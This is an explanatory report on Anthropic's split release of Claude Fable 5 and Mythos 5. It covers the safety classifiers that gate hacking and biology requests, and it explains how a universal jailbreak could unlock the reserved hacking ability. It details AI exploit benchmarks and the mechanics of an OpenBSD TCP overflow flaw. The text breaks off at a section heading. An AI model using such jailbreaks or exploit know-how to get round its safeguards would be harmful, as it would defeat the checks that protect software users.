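# The split release of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5

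## What did Anthropic release in June 2026, and to whom?

On 9 June 2026, the American company Anthropic released two versions of one AI model, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Both use the same weights, the numbers set during training that determine how a model responds, but they differ in their safeguards and in who may use them. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public with filters that block hacking work and most requests about biology and chemistry. It offered Mythos 5, with the hacking filters lifted, only to a limited group of organisations that defend important software and infrastructure.

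Claude is Anthropic's family of large language models, which answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks by operating other programs. For some time the Opus models were the most capable on general sale. "Mythos-class" is Anthropic's name for the tier above them. The first Mythos-class model, Claude Mythos Preview, appeared in April 2026, but Anthropic kept it from the public because it could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 was the first Mythos-class model for general use, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

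Fable 5 has the same hacking ability as Mythos 5 because the weights are the same, but its customers can't use that ability. Bloomberg Law's headline, *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026), slightly oversimplifies this. When a request touches a blocked subject, a separate system stops Fable 5 and the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback. At launch, Anthropic reported that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback, and that in those sessions Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5.

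Anthropic's descriptions differ slightly on how many safety filters, or classifiers, Mythos 5 omits. The launch announcement described safeguards as lifted "in some areas", while Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, written for developers, described the model as having no safety classifiers. The announcement seems more exact, because it set out different combinations of filters for different users. Cyber defenders would get the model without the cyber filters, and a planned programme for biologists would remove the biology and chemistry filters but keep the cyber ones.

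### Access and price

Developers could use Fable 5 from the first day through Anthropic's API, which lets other software send requests to the model, and through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Companies on Enterprise contracts that charge by usage also had access from the first day. Anthropic was more cautious with subscribers because it expected high demand and could not predict it well. The Pro, Max, Team and seat-based Enterprise plans included Fable 5 at no extra cost through 22 June. From 23 June, subscribers would have to buy usage credits to use the model until Anthropic had enough computing capacity to include it in the plans again.

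That offer lasted only three days before the US government's order of 12 June led Anthropic to switch off both models. Fable 5 came back on 1 July with tighter terms. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), subscribers on Pro, Max, Team and some Enterprise plans could use up to half of their weekly usage limit on it through 7 July, and needed credits after that.

Anthropic did not sell Mythos 5 to the general public, but offered it as an upgrade to organisations that already had Mythos Preview. These were chiefly members of Project Glasswing, its programme for using Mythos models defensively. Anthropic's April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), listed Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the first members. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also had access. A week before the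 June launch, Anthropic invited about 150 more, bringing the total to about 200, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). The number using a Mythos model on 9 June may have been lower, because each newcomer first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

Both models cost $10 per million tokens of input, the text a user sends, and $50 per million tokens of output, the text the model writes. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. Mythos Preview had cost $25 and $125, so the new price was 40% of the old. A security team that sent 100,000 tokens of code and received a 10,000-token report would have paid $3.75 with Mythos Preview and $1.50 with Mythos 5. Few of the early members had been paying the full rate, because Anthropic had promised up to $100 million in usage credits for the Preview period. For ordinary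 customers, the relevant comparison was Opus 4.8, which cost half as much as Fable 5 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*).

As a new condition, customers also had to let Anthropic keep all their traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days. This applied even to business customers whose agreements would otherwise have required Anthropic to store nothing. The company said it would not train models on this data. It wanted the records to detect attacks spread across many requests that each look innocent, and to find harmless requests that the filters had wrongly blocked.

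### Vulnerabilities, exploits and patches

A vulnerability is a mistake in software that lets someone do what its makers meant to prevent. Suppose an online shop displays each invoice at a web address ending in the invoice number, and its software never checks who is requesting the page. A customer who changes the last digit sees a stranger's name, home address and purchases.

While the shop's programmers do not know about the mistake, it is called a zero-day vulnerability because they have had zero days to fix it. Mythos Preview found one that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for strong security, for 27 years. Anyone who could connect to a machine running OpenBSD could have used the flaw to crash that machine.

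An exploit is working code that uses a flaw to make software do what an attacker wants. For the shop, it could be a few lines that step through every invoice number and save the results. Anthropic's progress report of 22 May, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), describes a more serious case in wolfSSL, a library of encryption code in billions of devices. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL and built an exploit for forging certificates, the digital documents that vouch for a website's identity. A thief with a forged certificate could run a copy of a bank's website that looked legitimate to customers. The maintainers of wolfSSL have since fixed the flaw.

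A patch corrects the flaw. The shop's programmers add a check that the person asking for an invoice is the person it belongs to, and because the software runs on the shop's own computers, this protects every customer at once. Most software is harder to repair because copies of it sit on phones, routers and hospital machines, and each copy stays open to attack until somebody installs the update. For that reason, researchers who find a flaw usually tell the maintainers privately and wait before they publish, a practice called coordinated disclosure. They usually wait 90 days, or about 45 days from the release of a patch if one comes sooner.

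Exploiting a flaw is often much harder than the invoice example suggests. A person or a model finds a flaw by reading the code, or feeding it odd inputs, and noticing that something goes wrong. Often the only visible result is a crash. An attacker who wants to control the machine has to turn that crash into something predictable, get past the operating system's protections, and sometimes combine several flaws because none is enough alone. Mythos Preview both found and exploited flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software that runs most of the world's servers, chaining several together to go from an ordinary user's access to complete control of the computer.

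AI models can be much better at finding vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. In May, Anthropic wrote that many generally available models could already find large numbers of vulnerabilities, though they missed the most sophisticated ones and were less effective than Mythos Preview at exploiting flaws. Academic researchers have built separate tests for exploitation, ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

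Anthropic classes a search for vulnerabilities as ambiguous, because people who protect software do it every day. It classes a request to build a chain of exploits as plainly harmful. Fable 5's filters are meant to stop both, but even exploits have legitimate uses. Companies hire specialists to attack their systems, which is called penetration testing, to learn which flaws an intruder could use. Skills and requests that are useful to both defenders and attackers are called "dual use". A filter that checks only the text of a request often can't tell whether a defender or an attacker sent it.

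### Safety classifiers and jailbreaks

The filters are safety classifiers, which are separate AI systems, smaller than the main model, that check a conversation as it happens and stop the main model from answering when they detect likely misuse. Like an email spam filter, they can miss something they should block or block something harmless. The second kind of error is called a false positive. For example, a programmer who asks Fable 5 for help with a bug in her own login page might get her answer from Opus 4.8 because the request resembled an attack. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to err heavily toward false positives, and acknowledged at launch that some users would find the classifiers frustrating.

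A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks a specific behaviour, much as an invented story might persuade a pharmacist to hand over one medicine without a prescription. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, as a stolen pad of signed prescriptions would give access to most of the pharmacy. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said that it was probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks entirely, and that it aimed to make them slow and costly enough to catch before anyone used them at scale. Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share weights, a universal jailbreak for hacking would give a Fable 5 customer much of what Anthropic reserves for approved users of Mythos 5.

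### From April to December 2026

The release came nine weeks after Mythos Preview, and Anthropic has replaced both models twice since. The main dates, all in 2026, are these:

- 7 April: Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing, and said that it did not plan to put this model on general sale.
- 22 May: Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities. It added that no company, itself included, yet had safeguards strong enough for a public release of such a model.
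- 2 June: In Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, among them suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It still described the necessary safeguards as something it had "yet to develop".
- 9 June: Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and said that its safeguards were now robust enough.
- 12 June: The US government barred all foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic switched them off for every customer the same day, as it explained in Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).
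- 26 June: The government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. It lifted its controls on both models on 30 June.
- 1 July: Fable 5 came back worldwide, which Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, confirmed.
- 21 August: Anthropic put Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a tool with which business customers scan their own code. They receive a list of flaws and suggested patches and cannot prompt the model directly, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026).
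- 1 September: Fable 5.1 went on general sale at the June price, while Mythos 5.1 stayed with vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).
- 6 October: Anthropic opened three levels of access to security professionals through its Cyber Verification Program, with Mythos 5.1 among the models on offer. The terms are in Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026).
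- 9 November: Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 and cut the price of both by a fifth, to $8 and $40, as Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reported.

As of early December, the current models are Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which, like the June pair, are one underlying model sold as two products at the same price. Fable 5.2 is available on the Pro, Max, Ultra, Team and Enterprise plans, through the API and on the three large cloud services, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. In most Claude applications, requests stopped by its cyber filters still go to Opus 4.8, while requests stopped by its biology filters go to the newer Opus 5. Mythos 5.2 is open only to organisations that pass Anthropic's checks, through either the Cyber Verification Program or a parallel scheme for the life sciences, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

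Anthropic has loosened its data retention rule somewhat. It still keeps traffic for 30 days by default, but some customers who had agreements that it would store nothing may keep those agreements for now. The company is preparing a system that will run its safety checks on records held in the customer's own infrastructure.

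## What could Mythos Preview do that earlier models could not?

Mythos Preview could turn software flaws into working exploits, often without human help, while earlier models nearly always failed. It was also better at finding flaws, but by a smaller margin. A month before Mythos Preview's launch, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported that the generally available Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, 14 of them of high severity. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to build exploits for the vulnerabilities it had found in Firefox, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts.

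According to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas et al., 2026), this second skill worried Anthropic's security team most. Mythos Preview could get a first foothold from a flaw and then combine several footholds into a complete attack.

### How Anthropic searched for flaws

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple procedure. The researchers put a program and its source code in a container, a sealed-off environment with no internet connection, and gave Mythos Preview a one-paragraph request that amounted to "please find a security vulnerability in this program". The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, and ran the program to check the guess, repeating these steps as needed. It then either stated that it had found nothing or wrote a report with steps for reproducing the flaw.

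The team ran many copies of the model in parallel and assigned each a different file so that they wouldn't all find the same bug. The model first ranked every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting bugs. A file that only defines constants would rank 1, and a file that processes data from the internet or checks logins might rank 5. The copies started with the highest-ranked files and worked down. Finally, another copy of Mythos Preview read each report and judged whether the flaw was real and important, which removed bugs that were real but trivial.

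The team looked for unknown flaws because Mythos Preview already scored close to the maximum on most older tests, and because it could not have memorised a flaw that nobody had reported. When a test uses known flaws, it is hard to tell skill from memory. In a few trials on old Linux flaws, for example, the model cited published exploitation guides.

Most of the published examples are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the memory set aside for it. A standard checking tool detects these errors reliably, so the team could confirm them without relying on the model's reports.

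### A 27-year-old mistake in OpenBSD

One of these searches turned up the old OpenBSD flaw. It was in the code for TCP, the protocol that most internet traffic uses to make sure data arrives complete.

TCP numbers every byte, and the receiver tells the sender which bytes have arrived. Since 1998, OpenBSD has let the receiver confirm separate ranges. If bytes 1 to 10 and 15 to 20 have arrived, the sender needs to resend only 11 to 14. The sender keeps a list of such gaps. When a new confirmation comes in, the code deletes any gap that has been filled. If it reveals a new gap further on, the code adds that gap to the end.

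The code checked that the end of a confirmed range fell within the data in transit, but it didn't check the start. This was usually harmless, since confirming bytes −5 to 10 had the same effect as confirming 1 to 10. But if a single confirmation deleted the only gap in the list and also added a new one, the code tried to attach the new gap to the one it had just deleted, and the machine crashed.

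That combination looks impossible because no ordinary starting number meets the conditions for both. To delete the gap at 11, the confirmed range has to start at or before 11. To add a new gap, it has to start after 20, the highest byte confirmed so far.

TCP's byte numbers return to zero after about 4.3 billion, like the hours on a clock. To work out which of two numbers came first, OpenBSD subtracted one from the other and checked whether the result was negative. On a clock, this amounts to checking which way around the dial is shorter. Suppose the gap is at 1 o'clock and the highest confirmed byte is at 3. The shorter way to 8 is backwards from 1 but forwards from 3, so 8 counts as both earlier than 1 and later than 3.

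This is an integer overflow, in which the difference between two numbers is too large for the space that holds it, so its sign flips. Genuine byte numbers are always too close together for that to happen. But because the code never checked the start of the range, an attacker could send a number far from the genuine ones and make both conditions true at once. Each piece of the code looks reasonable on its own, which may be why reviewers missed the flaw for 27 years.

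Anthropic ran its search on OpenBSD about a thousand times for under $20,000 in total, and the runs produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it.

### From flaws to exploits

The OpenBSD flaw lets an attacker crash a machine but not take it over. The system card for Mythos Preview, the technical report that accompanies the model, describes a repeatable test that Anthropic built from its Firefox work to measure how well models could do more than cause a crash. Each model received 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147 and that Mozilla had since fixed. It had to pick a promising crash and develop an exploit that copied a secret file, which code on a web page should never be able to do. Anthropic ran five trials from each group, or 250 in all.

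Mythos Preview produced working exploits 181 times. In 29 more trials it gained control of the processor's registers, the small stores that hold what the processor is working on, but fell one step short of running code of its choice. The exploits would not have taken over an ordinary user's computer, because the test left out the sandbox that separates a web page from the rest of the machine.

Nearly all of the 181 successes relied on the same two flaws, which Mythos Preview repeatedly picked out from different starting points. Anthropic then removed those two flaws and ran the test again, and Mythos Preview still beat the older models. Overall, it exploited four distinct flaws, while Opus 4.6 exploited only one, and did so unreliably.

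A broader comparison used programs from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that finds bugs by feeding open-source software random input. Anthropic ran each model once on about 7,000 entry points (places where a program accepts data) in roughly a thousand projects. It graded the worst crash the model could cause on a five-tier severity scale, from a basic crash at tier 1 to a full hijack at tier 5, in which the attacker controls which instructions the program runs next.

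| Model | Tiers 1 and 2 | Tiers 3 and 4 | Tier 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 (each) | 150 to 175 at tier 1, about 100 at tier 2 | 1, at tier 3 | 0 |
| Mythos Preview | 595 | A handful | 10 |

At the lower tiers, Mythos Preview caused two to four times as many crashes as the older models, depending on whether their counts for tiers 1 and 2 overlap. It also reached the top tier ten times, all on fully patched software, which the older models never did.

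The difference is smaller on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can trigger a known flaw from a short description. Opus 4.6 scored 0.67 and Mythos Preview scored 0.83, though scores this close to the maximum leave little room for a larger gap.

Mythos Preview also needed less human help. In FreeBSD, another operating system, it found a 17-year-old flaw and built an exploit that gave an outsider complete control of a server, with no human involved after the first request. Another company had shown that Opus 4.6 could exploit the same flaw, but only with human guidance. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning.

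Mythos Preview found several flaws in the Linux kernel that an attacker could trigger over a network, but it could not exploit any of them, even after several thousand scans, because the kernel has several layers of defences. Its successful Linux exploits all started from an ordinary user's account on the machine. It also found a flaw in a program that separates customers' virtual machines on a shared computer, but could not produce a working exploit.

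### Tests by outside researchers

According to Cheng and colleagues, no public test of exploitation was hard enough to measure Mythos Preview's ability when the model appeared. ExploitBench and ExploitGym followed in May. Both give the model a known flaw, so they measure exploitation separately from discovery.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested nine models on 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome and many other programs. Each model received the faulty code and the patch that corrects it, and V8's usual defences stayed on. Each model had three runs at each flaw, with up to 300 steps per run. Automatic checks, with no human or AI judge, recorded how far it got. The table covers three of the models and shows the number of flaws on which each one reached each stage.

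| Stage | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the faulty code | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Triggered the flaw | 37 | 27 | 24 |
| Gained some control inside V8's sandbox | 35 | 13 | 12 |
| Got past the sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 |
| Ran code of its own choosing | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The models' results are close together at the top of the table and far apart at the bottom. None of the eight publicly available models reached the last stage in this set-up, though OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached it on one flaw when it ran inside the company's own coding tool. Mythos Preview cost about $204 per run, compared with $51 for GPT-5.5 and $30 for Opus 4.7.

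Lee also examined some of the exploits by hand. For one flaw, he and another expert had discussed a plan of attack and dismissed it as too complex. He wrote that Mythos Preview carried out that plan "cleanly and flawlessly", though nobody had published the technique.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test, with 898 known flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. Each model had two hours per flaw, with standard defences switched off. Mythos Preview exploited 157, GPT-5.5 120, its predecessor GPT-5.4 54, and Opus 4.6 15. On the Linux kernel, which the researchers consider the hardest target, GPT-5.5 exploited 22 flaws and Mythos Preview exploited 12.

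These totals exclude cases in which a model broke in through a flaw other than the one it was given. With those cases included, Mythos Preview had 226 successes and GPT-5.5 had 210, a much narrower lead. Mythos Preview also worked from slightly different instructions than the other models.

The researchers then switched the standard defences back on and repeated the successful attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded again on 45 of the 157 flaws it had exploited earlier, and GPT-5.5 on 21 of its 120. Opus 4.6 failed on all 15 of its flaws.

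In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen security tests, mostly of exploitation, into a single index. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% range 3 to 13 months) and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (90% range 1 to 5 months).

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, looked at whole attacks as well as single flaws. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of UK AISI's expert-level hacking puzzles. No model could solve any of them before April 2025. UK AISI also built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps and would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in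 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

No one defended the simulated network, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. The model also failed at first on a second network, Cooling Tower, which imitates industrial equipment. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reported that UK AISI tested a newer version a month later, and that it took over The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. According to Epoch AI, Project Glasswing members received this stronger version in April, so some early comparisons with GPT-5.5 understated what those members had.

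XBOW, a company that sells automated penetration testing, tested Mythos Preview on websites with known flaws and counted a success only when the system proved that it could use the flaw. *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer cases than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when both models could read the source code. But XBOW was most impressed by how well the model read code, and rated it "good, but less powerful" at confirming exploits.

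The difference in targets probably explains much of the disagreement with ExploitBench. Writing an exploit for a browser engine requires close reasoning about code and memory. Website flaws often come from how somebody configured the site or combined its parts, which the source code may not show. XBOW also found that a cheaper model, given more time, could often get better results for the same money.

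*Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (Axios, 2026) reports that security companies consistently got the best results from Mythos-like models when experienced researchers guided the models and checked their findings. This is compatible with Anthropic's story of the untrained engineers, because a novice may be able to get one working exploit, but a company with hundreds of reports still needs experts to decide which ones matter.

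### Where the ability came from

Carlini and colleagues say Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to find or exploit flaws. They attribute the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. Writing an exploit takes much the same skills as other difficult programming. The model has to understand unfamiliar code, form a plan, test it, work out why it failed and try again, sometimes for hours. The general improvements also made Mythos Preview better at repairing flaws.

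One result from Wang and colleagues fits this explanation. They raised the time limit for each flaw from two hours to six for two models, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Opus 4.6 had almost all of its successes within the first 30 minutes, and the extra time hardly helped. Mythos Preview was still adding successes well after two hours. The ability to keep making progress for hours is useful in any long programming task.

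Outsiders can't verify the statement about training, and the word "explicitly" doesn't rule out incidental training. The model had evidently seen published exploitation guides, since it cited some of them. But if the explanation is broadly right, other companies will reach the same ability by making their models better at programming. Developers also can't easily leave it out of a model meant to be good at repairing software.

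### Could weaker models have found the same flaws?

Sceptics generally accepted that Mythos Preview was a strong model, but doubted that finding these flaws required it. The most widely cited test came from AISLE, a startup with its own AI system for finding vulnerabilities. AISLE's founder, Stanislav Fort, describes the test in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. He showed small, cheap models code that Anthropic had used as examples.

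All eight models spotted the FreeBSD flaw, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens. The OpenBSD flaw was harder. GPT-OSS-120b worked out the whole chain of errors, another model got most of the way, and a third reported that the code was safe. Fort concluded that the advantage lies more in the system around a model than in the model itself. He argued that a company could find more flaws by running cheap models over all its code than by running one brilliant model on code chosen by guesswork. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* cited AISLE's results in arguing that there was no reason to think Mythos Preview was unique.

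However, Fort gave the small models a great deal of help. He showed them only the faulty function, explained what it did, and in some cases added a hint, such as to consider numbers wrapping around. Anthropic's model had started with an entire operating system. A commenter under *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* said the real task is to find a needle in a haystack, while Fort's test was like telling a needle from a single straw. Fort wrote that the results were an upper limit on what these models could do unaided.

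False positives are a further problem. After a reader's challenge, Fort gave six of the models the FreeBSD function with the flaw already fixed, three times each. In 12 of the 18 runs, the model still reported a vulnerability. A tool that wrong about safe code would overwhelm its users with false reports if they ran it on thousands of files. Fort thinks this strengthens the case for a good surrounding system that checks each report before a person sees it.

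A second attempt used stronger models and gave them less help. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* describes running Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 three times each on five of Anthropic's examples. Both models always found the FreeBSD flaw and a flaw in Botan, an encryption library. Opus 4.6 also found the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs, while GPT-5.4 never did. Neither model fully identified the flaws in wolfSSL or in FFmpeg, a program that processes video.

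Vidoc Security told each model which file to examine, and the model divided that file into sections for separate copies to inspect. Anthropic used a similar procedure, assigning one file to each copy. The main difference is that Vidoc Security already knew which file contained the flaw, while Mythos Preview had to rank the files itself. Because the test covered only files with known flaws, the results don't show how many false positives the same method would produce across a whole operating system. They are still good evidence that an older model could recognise even the subtle OpenBSD error when given the right file.

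Neither company built a working exploit, and Vidoc Security did not try to. Fort asked his models how they would exploit the FreeBSD flaw and received some plausible plans, but he did not give the models the tools to carry them out. He acknowledged that Mythos-class models were distinctly better than other models at building exploits, but argued that defenders need to do this much less often than they need to find, sort and repair flaws.

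That argument is stronger for defenders than for deciding who should get the model, since an attacker does need the exploit. Exploits also have some defensive value. Anthropic's team might have dismissed the FreeBSD flaw as harmless, because a standard protection seemed to block any attack, but the working exploit showed that an attack was possible.

The online essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* also criticised AISLE's test for giving the models detailed context. Fort replied in a comment on the essay that readers should not confuse his "toy experiments" with AISLE's real record. Since mid-2025, AISLE's system has found more than 180 externally confirmed vulnerabilities in over 30 projects, including 15 in the widely used encryption library OpenSSL. It found them by searching live software with models that were available before Mythos Preview. These findings are stronger evidence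 for his position than the small-model test, although they also reflect the expertise that AISLE built into its system.

Results from curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, also support the sceptics. Its maintainers had already run several AI scanners over the code. Mythos Preview then found one minor vulnerability and reported four others that were not real. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it worked better than the earlier tools, though those tools may have left little for it to find.

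Epoch AI judged it unclear how much better Mythos Preview was than earlier models at finding software flaws. Glasswing members used it to find many flaws, but they also spent far more on the search than before. The closest to an equal comparison is Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test, which gave every model one run at each entry point. The older models caused fewer than half as many crashes as Mythos Preview, but each still caused at least 150.

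## How many unknown flaws were found, and how many were fixed?

By 2 November 2026, Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. Outside security firms had confirmed that 6,009 were real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 to the people who maintain the software, and they had fixed 629. Anthropic (2026) publishes these counts on its vulnerability disclosure dashboard.

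The largest number counts candidates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as distinct crashes or suspected vulnerabilities that Claude produced, before anyone checked them. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports without an outside check, in some cases because maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings, so the reported flaws are not a subset of the confirmed ones. The counts cover all Claude models, not only Mythos Preview, and exclude flaws that Project Glasswing members found in their own products.

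### The claim of "thousands" in April

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, Carlini and colleagues wrote that they had identified thousands of further vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, the top two of four levels. At that point, this was mostly a count of the model's own reports, of which human reviewers had examined 198. The reviewers gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases and a rating within one level in 98%. Carlini and colleagues reasoned that if the remaining findings held up equally well, Anthropic had found more than a thousand critical vulnerabilities and thousands of high-severity ones.

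The 198 reports were probably not a typical sample, because Anthropic sent its most severe findings to reviewers first. Outsiders could check very little themselves, because maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws and Anthropic kept the details of the rest private.

### Hashes as proof of possession

Anthropic published hashes of some of its findings so that others could check its claims later. A hash function turns a document of any length into a short string of characters. The same document always produces the same string, changing a single comma produces a different one, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the document from the string. Anthropic could therefore write up a flaw, publish only the hash, and release the write-up once the flaw was fixed. Anyone can then run the write-up through the same function, and if the result matches, Anthropic must have had that exact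 text when it published the hash.

A match doesn't show that a flaw is real or serious, since a mistaken report has a hash too. Two hashes can also stand for the same flaw. In November, Anthropic's public ledger of hashes had 7,349 entries, of which the company had marked about 1,650 as duplicates of its own other findings and withdrawn another 419. Anthropic takes each entry's "date committed" from its own records, and that date can be earlier than the day the hash was published, so outsiders can rely only on the publication date as proof.

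In April, Anthropic promised to release each write-up within 135 days of reporting the flaw. Write-ups for flaws reported by launch day were therefore due by 20 August. Progress was slow at first. In June, VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, found that the ledger had listed the same 27 fixed flaws since it opened nearly three weeks earlier. The FreeBSD flaw Anthropic had described in April was not on the ledger.

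By November the FreeBSD flaw was listed, and Anthropic had marked 217 entries as fixed, about 3% of the ledger. That number is the best indication of how many hashes it has opened. The dashboard counts more patches, probably because Anthropic keeps details sealed for a while after a patch. The dashboard doesn't separately count the hashes in the April post. One of those, for a flaw in software that runs virtual machines, was still sealed in July.

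### The open-source scans in May

Anthropic published the first substantial figures in its update of 22 May. Mythos Preview had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported 23,019 candidate flaws, rating 6,202 of them as high or critical severity. The table shows what happened to these more serious findings.

| Findings of high or critical severity | Number |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
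| Checked, mostly by outside firms | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as real and as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Anthropic used these numbers to estimate how many serious flaws the model had found in all. Reviewers had confirmed 1,094 of 1,752 findings (62.4%) as high or critical. Applying that rate to all 6,202 findings gives about 3,870, which Anthropic rounded to "nearly 3,900".

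The estimate assumes that the 4,450 unchecked findings would pass review at the same rate as the checked ones. If reviewers checked the most promising reports first, the true figure would be lower. The estimate also assumes that each finding was a separate, previously unknown flaw, but Anthropic counts a finding as real even if somebody had already reported the bug. It is therefore better read as the number of reports that would pass review than as the number of zero-days. It could also be too low, because it leaves out flaws that the model rated medium or low but reviewers would have upgraded.

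The May figures also cast some doubt on the model's severity ratings. Of the 1,587 real flaws, reviewers rated 493, almost a third, below high severity. That is hard to reconcile with the 89% agreement in April, or with the 88% that Anthropic reported in November for 1,868 findings. In the November data, Claude rated 1,430 findings as at least high, and security firms agreed on 1,373 of them (96%).

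The likely explanation is that the November comparison covers only findings in the ledger, which are those that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. Anthropic gives priority to serious findings, so those that a reviewer had downgraded were less likely to be included. The May figures are therefore probably a better guide to the model's unfiltered output. Even among the findings in the ledger, firms agreed with a rating of "critical" in only 170 of 302 cases, and usually lowered the others to "high".

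Far fewer flaws had been patched than confirmed. Maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high or critical flaws that Anthropic estimated it had reported. Anthropic had sent 175 of the 530 without review, and only the model had rated those. Another 827 confirmed flaws had not yet been reported.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Most reports were still early in the usual 90-day disclosure period. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and Anthropic could miss those fixes because it had to search for them itself. It also acknowledged that Mythos Preview was adding work to an already overloaded security system.

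In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) welcomed the discoveries but found it strange that almost none had been patched. He also objected that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without releasing details.

### What the partners reported

The same update gave a larger total of more than ten thousand high or critical vulnerabilities, which about 50 Glasswing partners found mostly by searching their own software. The partners reported these findings to Anthropic, and the outside firms that reviewed the open-source findings had no reported role in the total. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in one month* mistakenly placed these vulnerabilities in the 1,000 open-source projects.

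Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, reported 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Its team thought Mythos Preview produced fewer false positives than human testers. Outsiders can't check either statement because both are about Cloudflare's own systems.

Mozilla's result is easier to trust because it led to fixes in a public product. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Part of the increase may be due to greater effort, as Epoch AI warned about Glasswing results in general.

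Anthropic gave no total for the flaws that partners had patched, but it pointed to signs of faster repair. The latest release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, had more than five times its usual number of patches, and Microsoft expected its own patch counts to keep growing for some time. Those counts include fixes for flaws found by any means, so they don't show how much Mythos Preview contributed.

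The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that partners verified at least 129,000 vulnerabilities between April and July, according to Anthropic, and that the company's own open-source scans had added 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the combined total were high or critical. This smaller figure is the one comparable with May's ten thousand, which left out less serious flaws. The programme had expanded to about 200 organisations between the two counts.

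The 129,000 figure came from a survey that only some of the partners answered. Anthropic called the figure a likely undercount and expected the true impact to be at least five times higher. That estimate would be reasonable if the other partners found flaws at a similar rate, but organisations with a lot to report may have been more willing to answer.

### The load on maintainers

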